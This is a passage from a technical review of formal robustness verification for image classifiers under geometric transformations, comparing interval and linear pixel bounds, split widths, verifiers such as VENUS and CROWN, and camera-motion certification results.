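A second piece tightens the upper bound to min(δ, 2 − δ), which follows the tent exactly. The lower bound stays at 0, so the region between the bounds is the triangle under the tent, with an area of 1. This triangle is the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it. Piecewise linear bounds of this kind always enclose a convex region, so more pieces would not reduce the gap further.

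Splitting the range at δ = 1 instead makes the bounds exact, as it did for the stroke.

| Method | Verifier runs | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best single lines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two pieces above | 1 | 0 | min(δ, 2 − δ) | 1 |
| Two splits, cut at δ = 1 | 2 | exact | exact | 0 |

The remaining gap of 1 can prevent a proof. Three pixels change during this shift: the one that was white at the start, the one with the tent, and the one after it. Their values are max(0, 1 − δ), p(δ) and max(0, δ − 1), which always add to 1. Suppose a classifier's margin is the sum of the three minus 0.5, so the true margin is 0.5 at every shift. With piecewise bounds, the lower limits of all three pixels are 0 at δ = 1. The region therefore contains an all-black image, for which the margin is −0.5, and no verifier can prove the label from this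 region. Splitting the range at δ = 1 makes the bounds exact, and two verifier runs then prove the label.

The positions of the peaks are usually unknown and differ between pixels, so in practice the range is cut into equal parts. In a part of width w with the peak at its centre, the curve rises from 1 − w/2 to 1 and falls back. The best linear bounds are the constants 1 − w/2 and 1, which leave a gap of w²/2. If the peak is off centre, at a distance u from the nearer end, the gap is w·u, which is zero when the peak is at that end.

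Halving the split width w therefore cuts the worst-case gap to a quarter. Adding a second piece inside the split cuts the gap from w²/2 to w²/4, or by less than half if the peak is off centre. Interval bounds improve more slowly, because they lose w² on each split along the straight sides of the tent, or about 2w over the whole range. With splits of 0.01 pixels, interval bounds lose about 0.02, while linear bounds lose at most 0.00005.

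### Fitting two pieces

Batten and colleagues bound each pixel by

max_j (w_j·κ + b_j) ≤ p(κ) ≤ min_j (w′_j·κ + b′_j) for every κ in B,

with q lines on each side. To avoid having to work out which line covers which part of the box, they cut it into q subdomains beforehand and solve one linear program for each line. The program for a line minimises the average gap over the samples in that line's own subdomain, but it requires the line to stay on the right side of the samples in the whole box.

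The second requirement matters because the verifier applies every line over the whole range. Without it, the lower line for the left half of the tent would be δ, which equals 2 at a shift of 2, where the pixel is black. If the samples include both ends of the range and the program enforces the constraints at every sample, both lower lines are the constant 0.

Proposition 1 of their paper compares these separate programs with the joint problem. For any choice of subdomains, the separate programs' average gap over the samples is at least as large as that of the best joint solution, and for some choice the two are equal. The proof obtains equality by taking the lines of the best joint solution and assigning to each the part of the box where it is highest. This doesn't help find the subdomains, since one would need the joint solution first.

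Batten and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb to choose where to split the range into two pieces. They first fit one lower line and one upper line over the whole range. For the upper bound, they split at the sample where the pixel's value is furthest above the lower line, and for the lower bound, at the sample where it is furthest below the upper line. On the tent, the lower line is 0 and the highest sample is the one nearest the peak, so the rule splits the range in the right place.

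Finding the best dividing point seems feasible when there is only one parameter and few samples, although they call it infeasible. Two lines cross at most once, so it is enough to try each gap between neighbouring samples. This takes two small linear programs per gap for each bound, or about 2,000 with a thousand samples and 18 with the ten samples that Cohen and colleagues found sufficient for single lines.

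The correction works much as it does for a single line. The program splits the range where the lines cross, so that one line is the highest in each part, and searches each part for the largest violation. It then lowers all the lines by the largest violation in any part. Lowering each line by its own violation would need another check to be safe, because the crossing point would move and one line would become the highest in a strip where the program had not compared it with the curve.

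Batten and colleagues prefer adding linear pieces to splitting the parameter range because each split needs its own verifier run, while a second piece needs only a few more small linear programs before a single run. They make this argument for tight verifiers in particular, and the one they use, VENUS, is slow. It is a complete verifier that turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

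### Gains from the second piece

To test the pieces on their own, Batten and colleagues gave VENUS the whole parameter range in one run, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used 50 random MNIST test images and the same verifier for both kinds of bound, so the difference comes from the bounds. These are the results for a convolutional network with two layers:

| Transformation | Certified, single lines | Certified, two pieces | Neither proof nor counterexample, single lines | Neither, two pieces |
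| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 78% | 52% |
| Shearing, factor 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Scaling, factor 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 96% | 86% |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 98% | 68% |

For rotation, the number of certified images rose from 10 to 24, which is too large a change to be chance. The average time fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds because VENUS finished more often. These bounds come from the 2024 program whose Lipschitz constants Durand and colleagues later corrected, so the exact percentages could change a little in a rerun.

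On a small fully connected network with two layers, the pieces made little difference, partly because the ranges were so small that most pixel curves were nearly straight. Under shearing, VENUS either certified each image or found a counterexample, with both kinds of bound. It certified 20% of the images with single lines and 26% with two pieces. So for three of the 50 images, VENUS had found a counterexample in the looser single-line region even though every sheared copy gets the right label. Those counterexamples were images that no shear produces. An image counted as "falsified" in such tables may therefore still be robust, because the counterexample only has to lie in the region.

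On a six-layer fully connected network, VENUS certified almost nothing with either bound, but it found many more counterexamples with two linear pieces (32% compared with 12% for rotations of 15°).

How much the second piece tightens the bounds depends on the shape of the curve. Batten and colleagues found the greatest benefit for curves with one sharp corner, like the tent. When a curve has many peaks and dips, the two pieces have similar slopes, so the bound is close to a single line. For rotation, the relative advantage of the second piece kept growing up to 15 degrees.

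Their program gave two pieces to only one side of each pixel's range, either the lower or the upper. Durand and colleagues rebuilt it with two pieces on both sides and measured the average area between the bounds for rotations:

| Images and range | One side with two pieces | Both sides with two pieces | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 5° | 0.00948 | 0.00942 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 0.01094 | 0.01083 | 1.0% |
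| MNIST, 20° | 0.0933 | 0.0881 | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 0.151 | 0.140 | 7.3% |

The area differs far more between the two ranges than between columns. A range four times as wide has about nine times the area on MNIST and thirteen times on CIFAR-10. If the other 5° parts of the 20° range resemble the measured one, the four parts would have a total area of about 0.038 on MNIST and 0.043 on CIFAR-10, which is 57% and 69% less than the area of the best piecewise bounds for the whole range.

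Bounding four narrow ranges would take no longer than bounding the full range. The new program needed 36.2 seconds for an MNIST image at 20° and 7.0 seconds at 5°, so four narrow ranges would take about 28 seconds. On CIFAR-10 it needed 530.9 seconds at 20° and 98.7 at 5°, so four narrow ranges would take about 395. The search for the largest violation takes less work on a short range because the curve is simpler there.

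The remaining drawback of splitting is the three extra verifier runs, and whether they matter depends on the network. In the camera-motion tests by Durand and colleagues, computing the bounds took 42 seconds on MNIST, and the VENUS verifier took 8. On CIFAR-10, the bounds took 1,859 seconds and VENUS took 41. The verifier was slower only on traffic signs, where it took 5,324 seconds and the bounds took 293. The case for using several linear pieces instead of splitting is therefore good for the traffic-sign network and weak for the other two.

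### Narrower splits

Batten and colleagues also tested several pieces on a range that they had already split, and the advantage over single lines nearly disappeared. On the standard MNIST test with rotations of up to 30 degrees, single lines with VENUS certified 90.8% of the correctly classified images (89 of 98), and two pieces certified 92.9% (91 of 98). On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with shearing of up to 2%, single lines certified 65.0% and two pieces 66.0%. DeepG certified 54.2%, so nearly all of the improvement over it came from the stronger verifier, as Batten and colleagues acknowledge.

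The width of the splits in the MNIST test is not entirely clear. Batten and colleagues describe "10, 3-degree sub-problems", which would cover 30 degrees, but the range from −30° to 30° is 60 degrees wide. Cohen and colleagues read this as ten 6° splits, which fits the other numbers. When they reran DeepG with 6° splits, it certified 86 images, or 87.8%, the same rate that Balunović and colleagues reported in 2019 and Batten and colleagues used for comparison. If the 2024 test covered only 30 degrees, its 92.9% would be for an easier problem.

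With that reading, the results for the same network and range are:

| Program | Width of splits | Certified, out of 100 images | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepG, rerun by Cohen and colleagues | 6° | 86 | 48.4 s |
| Single lines with VENUS | 6° | 89 | 37.9 s |
| Two pieces with VENUS | 6° | 91 | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG, 10 samples | 6° | 86 | 0.13 s |
| DeepG, rerun by Cohen and colleagues | 1° | 98 | 210.7 s |
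| Super-DeepG, 10 samples | 1° | 98 | 0.40 s |

The 1° splits are enough to verify robustness for all 98 images that the network classifies correctly, including those that the 6° splits left undecided. DeepG also verifies all 98, so the gain comes from the narrower splits, not from Super-DeepG's changes to the method. Those changes only reduce the computation that narrow splits need.

The running times are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, while Batten and colleagues used a desktop processor without one. Cohen and colleagues took the 2024 program's published figures because they could not get the verifier it depends on to work. Some of the seventyfold difference between 28.3 and 0.40 seconds must therefore come from hardware. The certified rates don't depend on hardware, and the choice of verifier favours the 2024 program, which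 uses the complete verifier VENUS. Super-DeepG uses CROWN, an incomplete verifier that passes linear bounds through the network, but still certifies more images than the 2024 program did with wider splits.

The tent suggests why one-degree splits are enough. A preimage 10 pixels from the image centre moves about 1.05 pixels during a 6° turn and 0.17 pixels during a 1° turn. If it passes straight over a white pixel in the middle of the split, the average gap between the best lower and upper lines is 0.52 of the range from black to white for the 6° split and 0.09 for the 1° split. Few networks would keep their answer if many pixels could vary independently by half that range.

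Sixty splits take little computation when rotation is the only transformation, but the number of splits multiplies with each further parameter. Using several linear pieces may still be worthwhile with more parameters. So far the published programs have used them mainly with one parameter, and Batten and colleagues describe their violation search for one parameter only.

### Where narrower splits stopped helping

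FGV uses plain intervals with a huge number of narrow splits instead of linear bounds, and this works on networks trained for FGV. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, FGV certifies 63.2% with splits of 0.0002°, and Super-DeepG certifies 63.1% with splits of 0.0125° in about the same time. The linear bounds thus allow splits 62 times as wide on CIFAR-10, and 8 times as wide on MNIST (2° for Super-DeepG, 0.25° for FGV).

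On networks trained in other ways, FGV did much worse. Cohen and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR-10 network that DeepG's developers had trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network:

| Program | Width of splits | Number of splits | Certified | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
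| FGV | 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44.4 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

The network classifies 74% of these images correctly. FGV also levelled off on DeepG's other networks, at 24% for CIFAR-10 scaling (Super-DeepG reached 75%), 23% for shearing (69%) and 70% for MNIST rotation (98%).

Cohen and colleagues blame loose interval bounds, and these certainly explain why FGV needs such narrow splits. Intervals let errors pile up that would cancel in reality, as in the toy network of Singh and colleagues, and larger weights make them grow faster. The effect is strong. At a split width of 0.0002°, the average pixel interval for CIFAR-10 rotation is 0.00005 wide, about one seventieth of a single grey level in an 8-bit image. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* compares four ways of training a network for this rotation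 test, all certified by FGV:

| Training | Accuracy on unrotated images | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated images only | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Rotated images, altered to fool the network | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Intervals of equal width around rotated images | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| FGV's own intervals for small rotations | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Even a seventieth of a grey level was too much uncertainty for nearly every image in the first row.

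Loose intervals can't explain a rate that stays at 23% however narrow the splits become. As a split shrinks, its pixel intervals shrink to a single image, for which interval arithmetic gives the network's exact scores. Super-DeepG proved the right label for 65 images over the whole range, so for each of them the right label's smallest margin over that range is above zero. Once the splits are narrow enough, FGV has to certify all 65, at least in exact arithmetic.

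The splits were probably narrow enough for the remaining images. Reducing their width from 0.0002° to 0.000002° should make the output intervals about a hundred times narrower, yet this certified only four more images. If the splits were still too wide, at least 42 others would need margins hundreds of times smaller than those of the 19 images certified first, or intervals that grow hundreds of times faster. Their margins can't be that small, because Super-DeepG certified these images with 1° splits even though its own bounds also lose some of the margin.

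Rounding might explain the result of the last refinement, to 0.000002°. FGV is built on PyTorch, which uses 32-bit numbers by default. If FGV uses them too, its coordinates are rounded to steps of about a millionth of a pixel. A preimage 10 pixels from the centre moves only about a third of that during a turn of 0.000002°, so the computed intervals could hardly get any narrower. But rounding doesn't explain why the refinement to 0.00002° gained so little, because the movement is then still several times the rounding step.

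Another possibility is that FGV's code prepared the images differently from the way this network requires, for example by scaling the pixel values differently. The network would then give wrong answers for many images at any split width, which would put a ceiling on the certified rate. That ceiling might well be similar for rotation, scaling and shearing, as it was on CIFAR-10.

The results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fit this guess. Cohen and colleagues tested a network from the 2024 verification competition that had no geometric training. FGV levelled off at 35% for scaling and 47% for shearing, while Super-DeepG reached 36% and 48%. So FGV can nearly match linear bounds on a network that its developers didn't train, and the large shortfall appears only on DeepG's networks. The shortfall could still have a different cause, such as larger weights in those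 networks.

Cohen and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. A simple check would be to rotate the 100 test images with FGV's code at a few hundred exact angles and run the network on the results. If the network mislabelled most of the images that Super-DeepG certified, the two programs would be checking different inputs, and the 23% would not be evidence about intervals.

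## Several transformations at once, and camera motion

Two photographs of the same sign usually differ in angle, position, size and brightness at once. Certifying rotations and scalings separately does not cover an image that is both rotated and scaled. To cover it, the parameter box needs an interval for each transformation, and the verifier has to handle all combinations of their values.

### Undoing the steps in reverse order

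Suppose the software rotates an image by φ and then shifts it by (a, b). To find the preimage of pixel (x, y), it undoes the shift, which gives (x − a, y − b), and then rotates that point back by φ. If it shifts first and rotates second, it rotates (x, y) back and then subtracts (a, b). For a 10° rotation and a 2-pixel shift, the two preimages are 0.35 pixels apart, so a certificate for one order doesn't automatically cover the other.

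Rotation and uniform scaling are simpler, because their order makes no difference. With contrast α and brightness β added, the pixel's value is

p = α·I(u, v) + β, where u = (x cos φ + y sin φ)/λ and v = (−x sin φ + y cos φ)/λ.

This is one function of four parameters.

### Loss from the steps and loss from the shape

Each added geometric parameter enlarges the set of points a pixel can come from. Under rotations of up to 5° either way, the preimage of the pixel at (10, 10) moves along an arc 2.5 pixels long. If the image can also grow or shrink by up to 5%, the preimage can lie anywhere in a curved patch about 1.4 pixels deep, with an area of 3.5 square pixels.

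A program that bounds each step in turn encloses this patch loosely. Undoing the scaling puts both coordinates between 9.52 and 10.53. The two are always equal, but the program treats them as independent when it undoes the rotation, and gets a square of 2.87 by 2.87 pixels, more than twice the area of the patch. With a further transformation, the program would start from that square and enlarge it again. DeepG avoids this loss of precision by fitting its bounds to the whole composition.

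The shape of p causes a separate loss that fitting the whole composition does not remove. With two parameters the pixel curve becomes a surface, and a single plane has to stay below all of it. If a pixel's value rises from 0 to 1 as the image shifts by δ, from 0 to 1 pixel, the value is δ and a linear bound is exact. A linear bound is also exact when only the contrast factor α changes. When both vary, the value is α·δ, which is a twisted surface. For α between 0.95 and 1.05, the best planes are 0.95δ and 1.05δ, and the average gap between them is 0.05. The step-by-step rule for products would give the same gap here because α and δ are independent, so the whole loss comes from the twist.

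More generally, a term c·κ₁·κ₂ leaves an average gap of |c|·w₁·w₂/2 between the best lower and upper planes on a box with sides w₁ and w₂. Halving both sides cuts the gap to a quarter but replaces one box with four.

### Slopes multiply along the chain and add across parameters

The correction that makes a plane sound needs a slope limit for each parameter. For the combination above, the chain rule gives

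∂p/∂φ = α(∂I/∂u · v − ∂I/∂v · u),
∂p/∂λ = −(α/λ)(∂I/∂u · u + ∂I/∂v · v),
∂p/∂α = I(u, v),
∂p/∂β = 1.

When transformations are combined, their factors multiply. Under rotation alone, the pixel at (10, 10) can change by at most 20 per radian. If the image can also shrink to 95%, the pixel's preimage can lie further out and move faster, which raises the limit to 21.1. Adding a contrast factor of up to 1.05 raises it to 22.1.

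Across parameters, the effects add up. Half the slope limit times the width of the interval says how far p can move from its value at the centre of the box because of that parameter:

| Parameter | Width of the interval | Slope limit | Largest change from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation, ±5° | 0.175 radians | 22.1 | 1.93 |
| Scaling, ±5% | 0.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 |
| Contrast, ±5% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
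| Brightness, ±0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |

The sum is 3.15, but the pixel's value stays roughly between 0 and 1, so the search for the largest violation has to cut the box many times before its limit is useful. Almost all the cuts are along rotation and scaling. Brightness adds no work to DeepG's search, because the violation changes at a constant rate in β and the shortcut for slopes of constant sign removes that dimension immediately. A program could also fix the plane's slope in β at 1 and leave brightness out of the fit.

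### What each extra parameter costs

Cohen and colleagues give formulas for the general case of Super-DeepG, and we can easily count the growth from them. The table assumes 250 search cells and 10 splits per parameter.

| | 1 parameter | 2 parameters | 4 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknowns in each fit (d + 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate planes from 10 samples | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| Candidate planes from 1,000 samples | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.3 trillion |
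| Search cells per pixel and split (N^d) | 250 | 62,500 | 3.9 billion |
| Splits, each with a verifier run (s^d) | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Fitting the plane is hardly any harder with four parameters. The linear program has only five unknowns, and trying all the candidates takes little compute as long as ten samples are enough. Ten may be too few, because a four-dimensional box has 16 corners. Most corners then have no sample nearby, and the plane has to extrapolate there. Cohen and colleagues tested ten samples only on transformations with one parameter.

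The fixed grid is the main obstacle. It grows even faster than the table shows, because the correction adds one term per parameter. If the terms are equally large, a program with four parameters needs four times as many cells along each side as a program with one to keep the same tolerance. DeepG's search is less affected because it doesn't have to evaluate every cell.

Splitting also multiplies the verifier's work. Halving a four-parameter box along every side gives 16 splits, and a program that can handle 60 splits for a rotation can handle fewer than three per parameter when there are four.

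### Certified rates for combined transformations

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on six combinations of transformations and trained a separate network for each, using images transformed in the same way. "Wrong label found" is the share of images for which the network mislabeled at least one of 100 randomly transformed versions.

| Images and ranges | Parameters | Wrong label found | Certified |
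| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 4 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 5 | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST: rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3 | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST: scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3 | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 2 | 5.6% | 54.2% |
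| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 4 | 3.8% | 54.4% |

Interval bounds certified at most 3.5% in any row and 0% in four of the six, so DeepG's advantage over them is at least as clear here as for single transformations. DeepG's own rates are lower than for single transformations. On MNIST it certified 87.8% for rotations of up to 30°, but only 34.0% for rotations of up to 5° combined with mild scaling and lighting changes. The second row has one more parameter than the first but more than twice the certified rate, probably because all its parameter ranges are much narrower. The width of the ranges seems to matter more than the number of parameters, although the rows also differ in their networks.

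The random test is weaker evidence here than for a single rotation. A hundred random angles in a 10° range lie about 0.1° apart on average, but a hundred points in a box with four parameters amount to only about three values per parameter, and a network could easily fail somewhere between them. So in the first row, the 66% of images without a certificate may include some on which the network fails.

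The fifth row is the only combination on which Batten and colleagues tested their bounds. They cut the box into four splits by halving each range, and needed 239.5 seconds per image with single planes and 204.9 with two pieces. Their 65.0% and 66.0% are hard to compare with DeepG's 54.2%, because they come from a stronger verifier and probably from a different set of images. DeepG's figure fits 39 of 72 correctly classified images, while theirs fit 65 and 66 out of 100 and cannot be shares of 72. The stronger verifier surely helped, but it is unclear by how much.

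Cohen and colleagues ran one test with two parameters, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 1 pixel either way on MNIST. Splitting the shifts into 0.2 by 0.2 pixel boxes gives 10 × 10 = 100 boxes per image. The network classified 99 of 100 images correctly, and DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 98 of them. DeepG took 460.93 seconds per image on a CPU, and Super-DeepG took 1.34 seconds on a GPU.

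This test is easier for linear bounds than it may appear. A preimage crosses the border of an interpolation region only when the shift passes a whole number of pixels, and the shifts −1, 0 and 1 are all edges of splits, so no split contains a kink. The only remaining nonlinearity is the twist from the product s·t. Its coefficient is at most 2, so the best planes are on average at most 2 × 0.2 × 0.2/2 = 0.04 apart, and much closer wherever the image is smooth. If rotation varied too, the kinks would cross the boxes in different places for different pixels, and no choice of splits could line up with all of them.

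Among the programs that fit planes to samples, only DeepG has published certified rates for image classifiers under transformations with more than two parameters. Cohen and colleagues say that compositions of transformations fit their framework, but they do not test any. Batten and colleagues search for the largest violation over one parameter, and they do not explain how they adapted this search to rotation combined with shearing.

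### When the camera moves

If a camera turns or moves instead of someone editing its picture, the image changes in perspective. Durand and colleagues compute pixel bounds for this case. They assume a flat subject, such as a traffic sign or the ground, and a camera without lens distortion. A formula called a homography then connects the two views. It sends the point (u₀, v₀) of the first view to

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃)/D, v = (H₂₁u₀ + H₂₂v₀ + H₂₃)/D, with D = H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃.

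Rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts are the special cases with D = 1. In general D varies across the image, because it accounts for depth, and this is why the far end of a runway looks narrower than the near end. The nine numbers come from the matrix

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where K holds the focal length f (in pixels) and the image centre, R is the camera's turn, t its displacement, and n and d give the direction and distance of the flat surface. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, so the result also holds for scenes that aren't flat. If the camera moves, it holds only for flat ones with nothing in front of them.

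Turning sideways (yaw) by an angle ψ shows what the denominator does. A pixel at a horizontal distance X from the image centre looks in a direction θ = arctan(X/f) away from the camera's axis. The horizontal coordinate of its preimage simplifies to

f·tan(θ + ψ).

The tangent grows without limit as θ + ψ approaches 90°, where the pixel's viewing ray is parallel to the original image plane. The critical angle is therefore ψ = 90° − θ, which Durand and colleagues write as arctan(f/X). The preimage's speed, f/cos²(θ + ψ), is also unbounded there, so the correction has no Lipschitz constant to use. In their tests, the critical angles were between 72° and 90°, and the turns were at most 20°. At 20°, even the outermost pixels' preimages move only about 1.6 times as fast as the central pixel's preimage does at the start of the turn.

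The table gives the percentage of images certified with VENUS on one network from each dataset. Roll turns the camera about its viewing direction, and pitch tilts it up or down. Turns range from 0° to 5° and movements from 0 to 1 metre.

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roll | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 50 | 21 | 0 |
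| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll is an ordinary rotation of the image. If we simplify by assuming a level camera over flat ground, moving the camera sideways is an ordinary shear, since near points shift more than distant ones. Durand and colleagues suggest that networks do better on these two transformations because training often includes them. The distances in metres mean little for a handwritten digit, because the result depends on the assumed camera height.

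Much of the difference between roll and yaw probably comes from how far each moves the image. A critical angle of at least 72° means that the focal length is at least about 1.5 times the image's width, or about 42 pixels for MNIST. A yaw of 5° then moves the preimage of the central pixel by at least 3.6 pixels, and almost the whole digit shifts sideways with it. A roll of 5° moves the corner's preimage by 1.7 pixels and does not move the centre. At a yaw of 10°, where the certified rate on MNIST was zero, the digit shifts by more than 7 of the image's 28 columns. A fully connected network without special training may well misread it, and in that case tighter bounds would not help.

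Some of the low rates come from the verifier. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, Durand and colleagues certified 6% for yaw, but VENUS ran out of time on another 50%. On the MNIST network in the table, VENUS never ran out of time, but it found points in the bounded region that the network misclassified, and these may not be images that a camera could take. The tests also appear to bound each 5° range in one piece, although Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy for large ranges.

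They also trained a small classifier, without robustness training, to say whether a runway is visible in landing images scaled down to 32 × 32 pixels. It was right on 594 of 656 test images. They certified 16% of the images they tested for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for turns of up to 1°.

The 16% is surprisingly low. For a camera 50 metres above the ground, their formula turns 10 centimetres of sideways movement into a shear of 0.002, which moves a preimage at the edge of such a small image by about 0.03 pixels, so hardly any pixel value could change by more than 0.03. A network without robust training can be sensitive even to changes that small, but the search tolerance may also have contributed. It was 0.01 in the benchmark tests, and if the runway tests used the same value, it could have loosened the bounds by about as much as the movement changed most pixels. Rerunning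 the runway tests with a tolerance of 0.001 would show how much of the failure is due to the network.

### Objects that move separately

All these methods transform the whole image in the same way, but the parts of a real scene often move differently. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) give each object its own transformation in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They study neural networks that steer a simple simulated machine from pictures of it, and bound where the machine can be after each time step.

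One of their machines, Acrobot, has two arms joined end to end. The first arm rotates about a fixed point by θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂, and the software then shifts it to the end of the first arm, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length in pixels. The method has four steps:

1. DeepG computes linear bounds for the pixels of each arm, and for a mask that marks which pixels the arm covers.
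2. CROWN combines these into bounds on the full picture. Each pixel is the mask times the arm's colour, plus one minus the mask times whatever lies behind.
3. CROWN passes the picture's bounds through the network, which gives a range for the steering command.
4. The machine's equations of motion turn the ranges of state and command into a box that contains every possible next state. That box is the starting point for the next time step.

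The final result is a set of reachable states, whereas certifying a classifier would give a guaranteed label. The second arm has three parameters, its angle and the two coordinates of its shift, and the method passes on their ranges as separate intervals. The true shifts lie on an arc, so the box formed by these intervals also includes pictures in which the second arm is detached from the end of the first. The method also blends the arms step by step, using products of masks and colours. Estornell and colleagues judge from pictures of the bounds that blending loosens them only a little, but they do not measure that step alone.

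Estornell and colleagues tested three machines with six-layer networks and colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the pictures took 4.32 seconds for a pendulum, 17.28 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26.20 for Acrobot. The boxes stayed useful for several time steps but grew looser with each one, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. They measured the looseness by comparing the boxes with simulated states. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true looseness is at most what they measured. The loosest results came from the Acrobot network with the largest images. This may reflect the image size or a more erratic network, since they trained a separate network for each size.

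## From pixel bounds to a certificate for the network

Linear pixel bounds give tighter results than intervals only if the network verifier uses the parameter that all the pixels share. Suppose two pixel values both stay within 0.05 of this parameter, κ, which runs from 0 to 1. Interval bounds place each pixel between −0.05 and 1.05, so their difference lies between −1.1 and 1.1. With linear bounds, the difference is at most (κ + 0.05) − (κ − 0.05) = 0.1 and at least −0.1, because κ cancels. The first layer of an image classifier computes many weighted differences of this kind, for instance to detect edges, so the bounds are tighter from that layer onward.

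### Carrying the bounds back to κ

DeepPoly and CROWN use essentially the same procedure, called back-substitution. In most of the networks discussed here, a hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on h = max(0, z), an operation called ReLU. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

The verifier uses the upper line and one of the two lower ones. To bound the margin from below, it works backwards from the output:

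1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each output by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative, so the expression can only get smaller.
3. It writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collects the terms. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.
4. It replaces each pixel by its lower or upper line in κ, following the same sign rule. This leaves one linear function of κ, whose smallest value over the box is at a corner.

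Step 2 needs l and u for every hidden neuron. The verifier computes them by running the same procedure for each neuron, layer by layer from the input, so the shared parameter also tightens the bounds in the hidden layers.

As an example, let the two pixels feed one neuron with z = p₁ − p₂, and let the margin be 0.2 + p₁ − 2h. The linear bounds put z between −0.1 and 0.1, so h ≤ (z + 0.1)/2, and

margin ≥ 0.2 + p₁ − (p₁ − p₂ + 0.1) = 0.1 + p₂ ≥ κ + 0.05.

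The margin is therefore at least 0.05 for every κ. Using intervals at either stage loses the proof:

| Bounds used | Range of z | Lower limit on the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals throughout | −1.1 to 1.1 | −2.05 |
| Intervals for z, linear bounds for the margin | −1.1 to 1.1 | −0.95 |
| Linear bounds throughout | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

CROWN-IBP, a faster variant of CROWN, uses the mixture in the middle row. On narrow splits the mixture may loosen the bounds only slightly, because the hidden intervals are then narrow as well. Cohen and colleagues use either CROWN or CROWN-IBP with Super-DeepG. They built the pixel bounds into auto_LiRPA, a software library for back-substitution, as an extra first layer that takes κ as its input. The verifier then treats the transformation and classifier as a single network with one input per parameter.

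The pixel bounds don't capture how the pixels' errors relate to each other. If both pixels in the example always equal κ, the true margin is never below 0.2. The verifier must still allow for an image with p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = −0.05 at κ = 0, which lowers the margin it can prove by 0.15.

The same loss has a simple formula for any weighted sum of pixels. Let m_i(κ) be the line halfway between a pixel's two bounds and r_i(κ) half the distance between them. With weights a_i and a constant b, the lower limit is the smallest value over κ of

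Σ a_i m_i(κ) + b − Σ |a_i| r_i(κ).

Weights of opposite sign can cancel in the first sum, but the second uses their absolute values, so every pixel's error reduces the margin. If 200 pixels have weights of ±0.1 and their upper and lower bounds are 0.1 apart, the verifier subtracts 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0 from the margin, even if the actual errors almost cancel.

### A tighter verifier on the same kind of bounds

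Replacing a ReLU by straight lines adds looseness of its own. VENUS, the complete verifier that Batten and colleagues use, avoids it with a variable δ for each undecided neuron, which can only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver searches over the values of δ together with κ and the pixels. In the worst case, the search time doubles with each extra neuron of this kind.

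VENUS also accepts any number of linear constraints on a pixel. Batten and colleagues used this to require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, a range that sloping lines often leave. In the running example of Balunović and colleagues, the pixel's fitted upper line is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which is above 1 for angles below 0.08 radians, and the correction raises it further. In the two-pixel example, the constraint p₂ ≥ 0 rules out the image with p₂ = −0.05, so the worst case moves to κ = 0.05 and the smallest margin in the region rises from 0.05 to 0.10. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per pixel, so it would have to choose between p₂ ≥ 0 and p₂ ≥ κ − 0.05.

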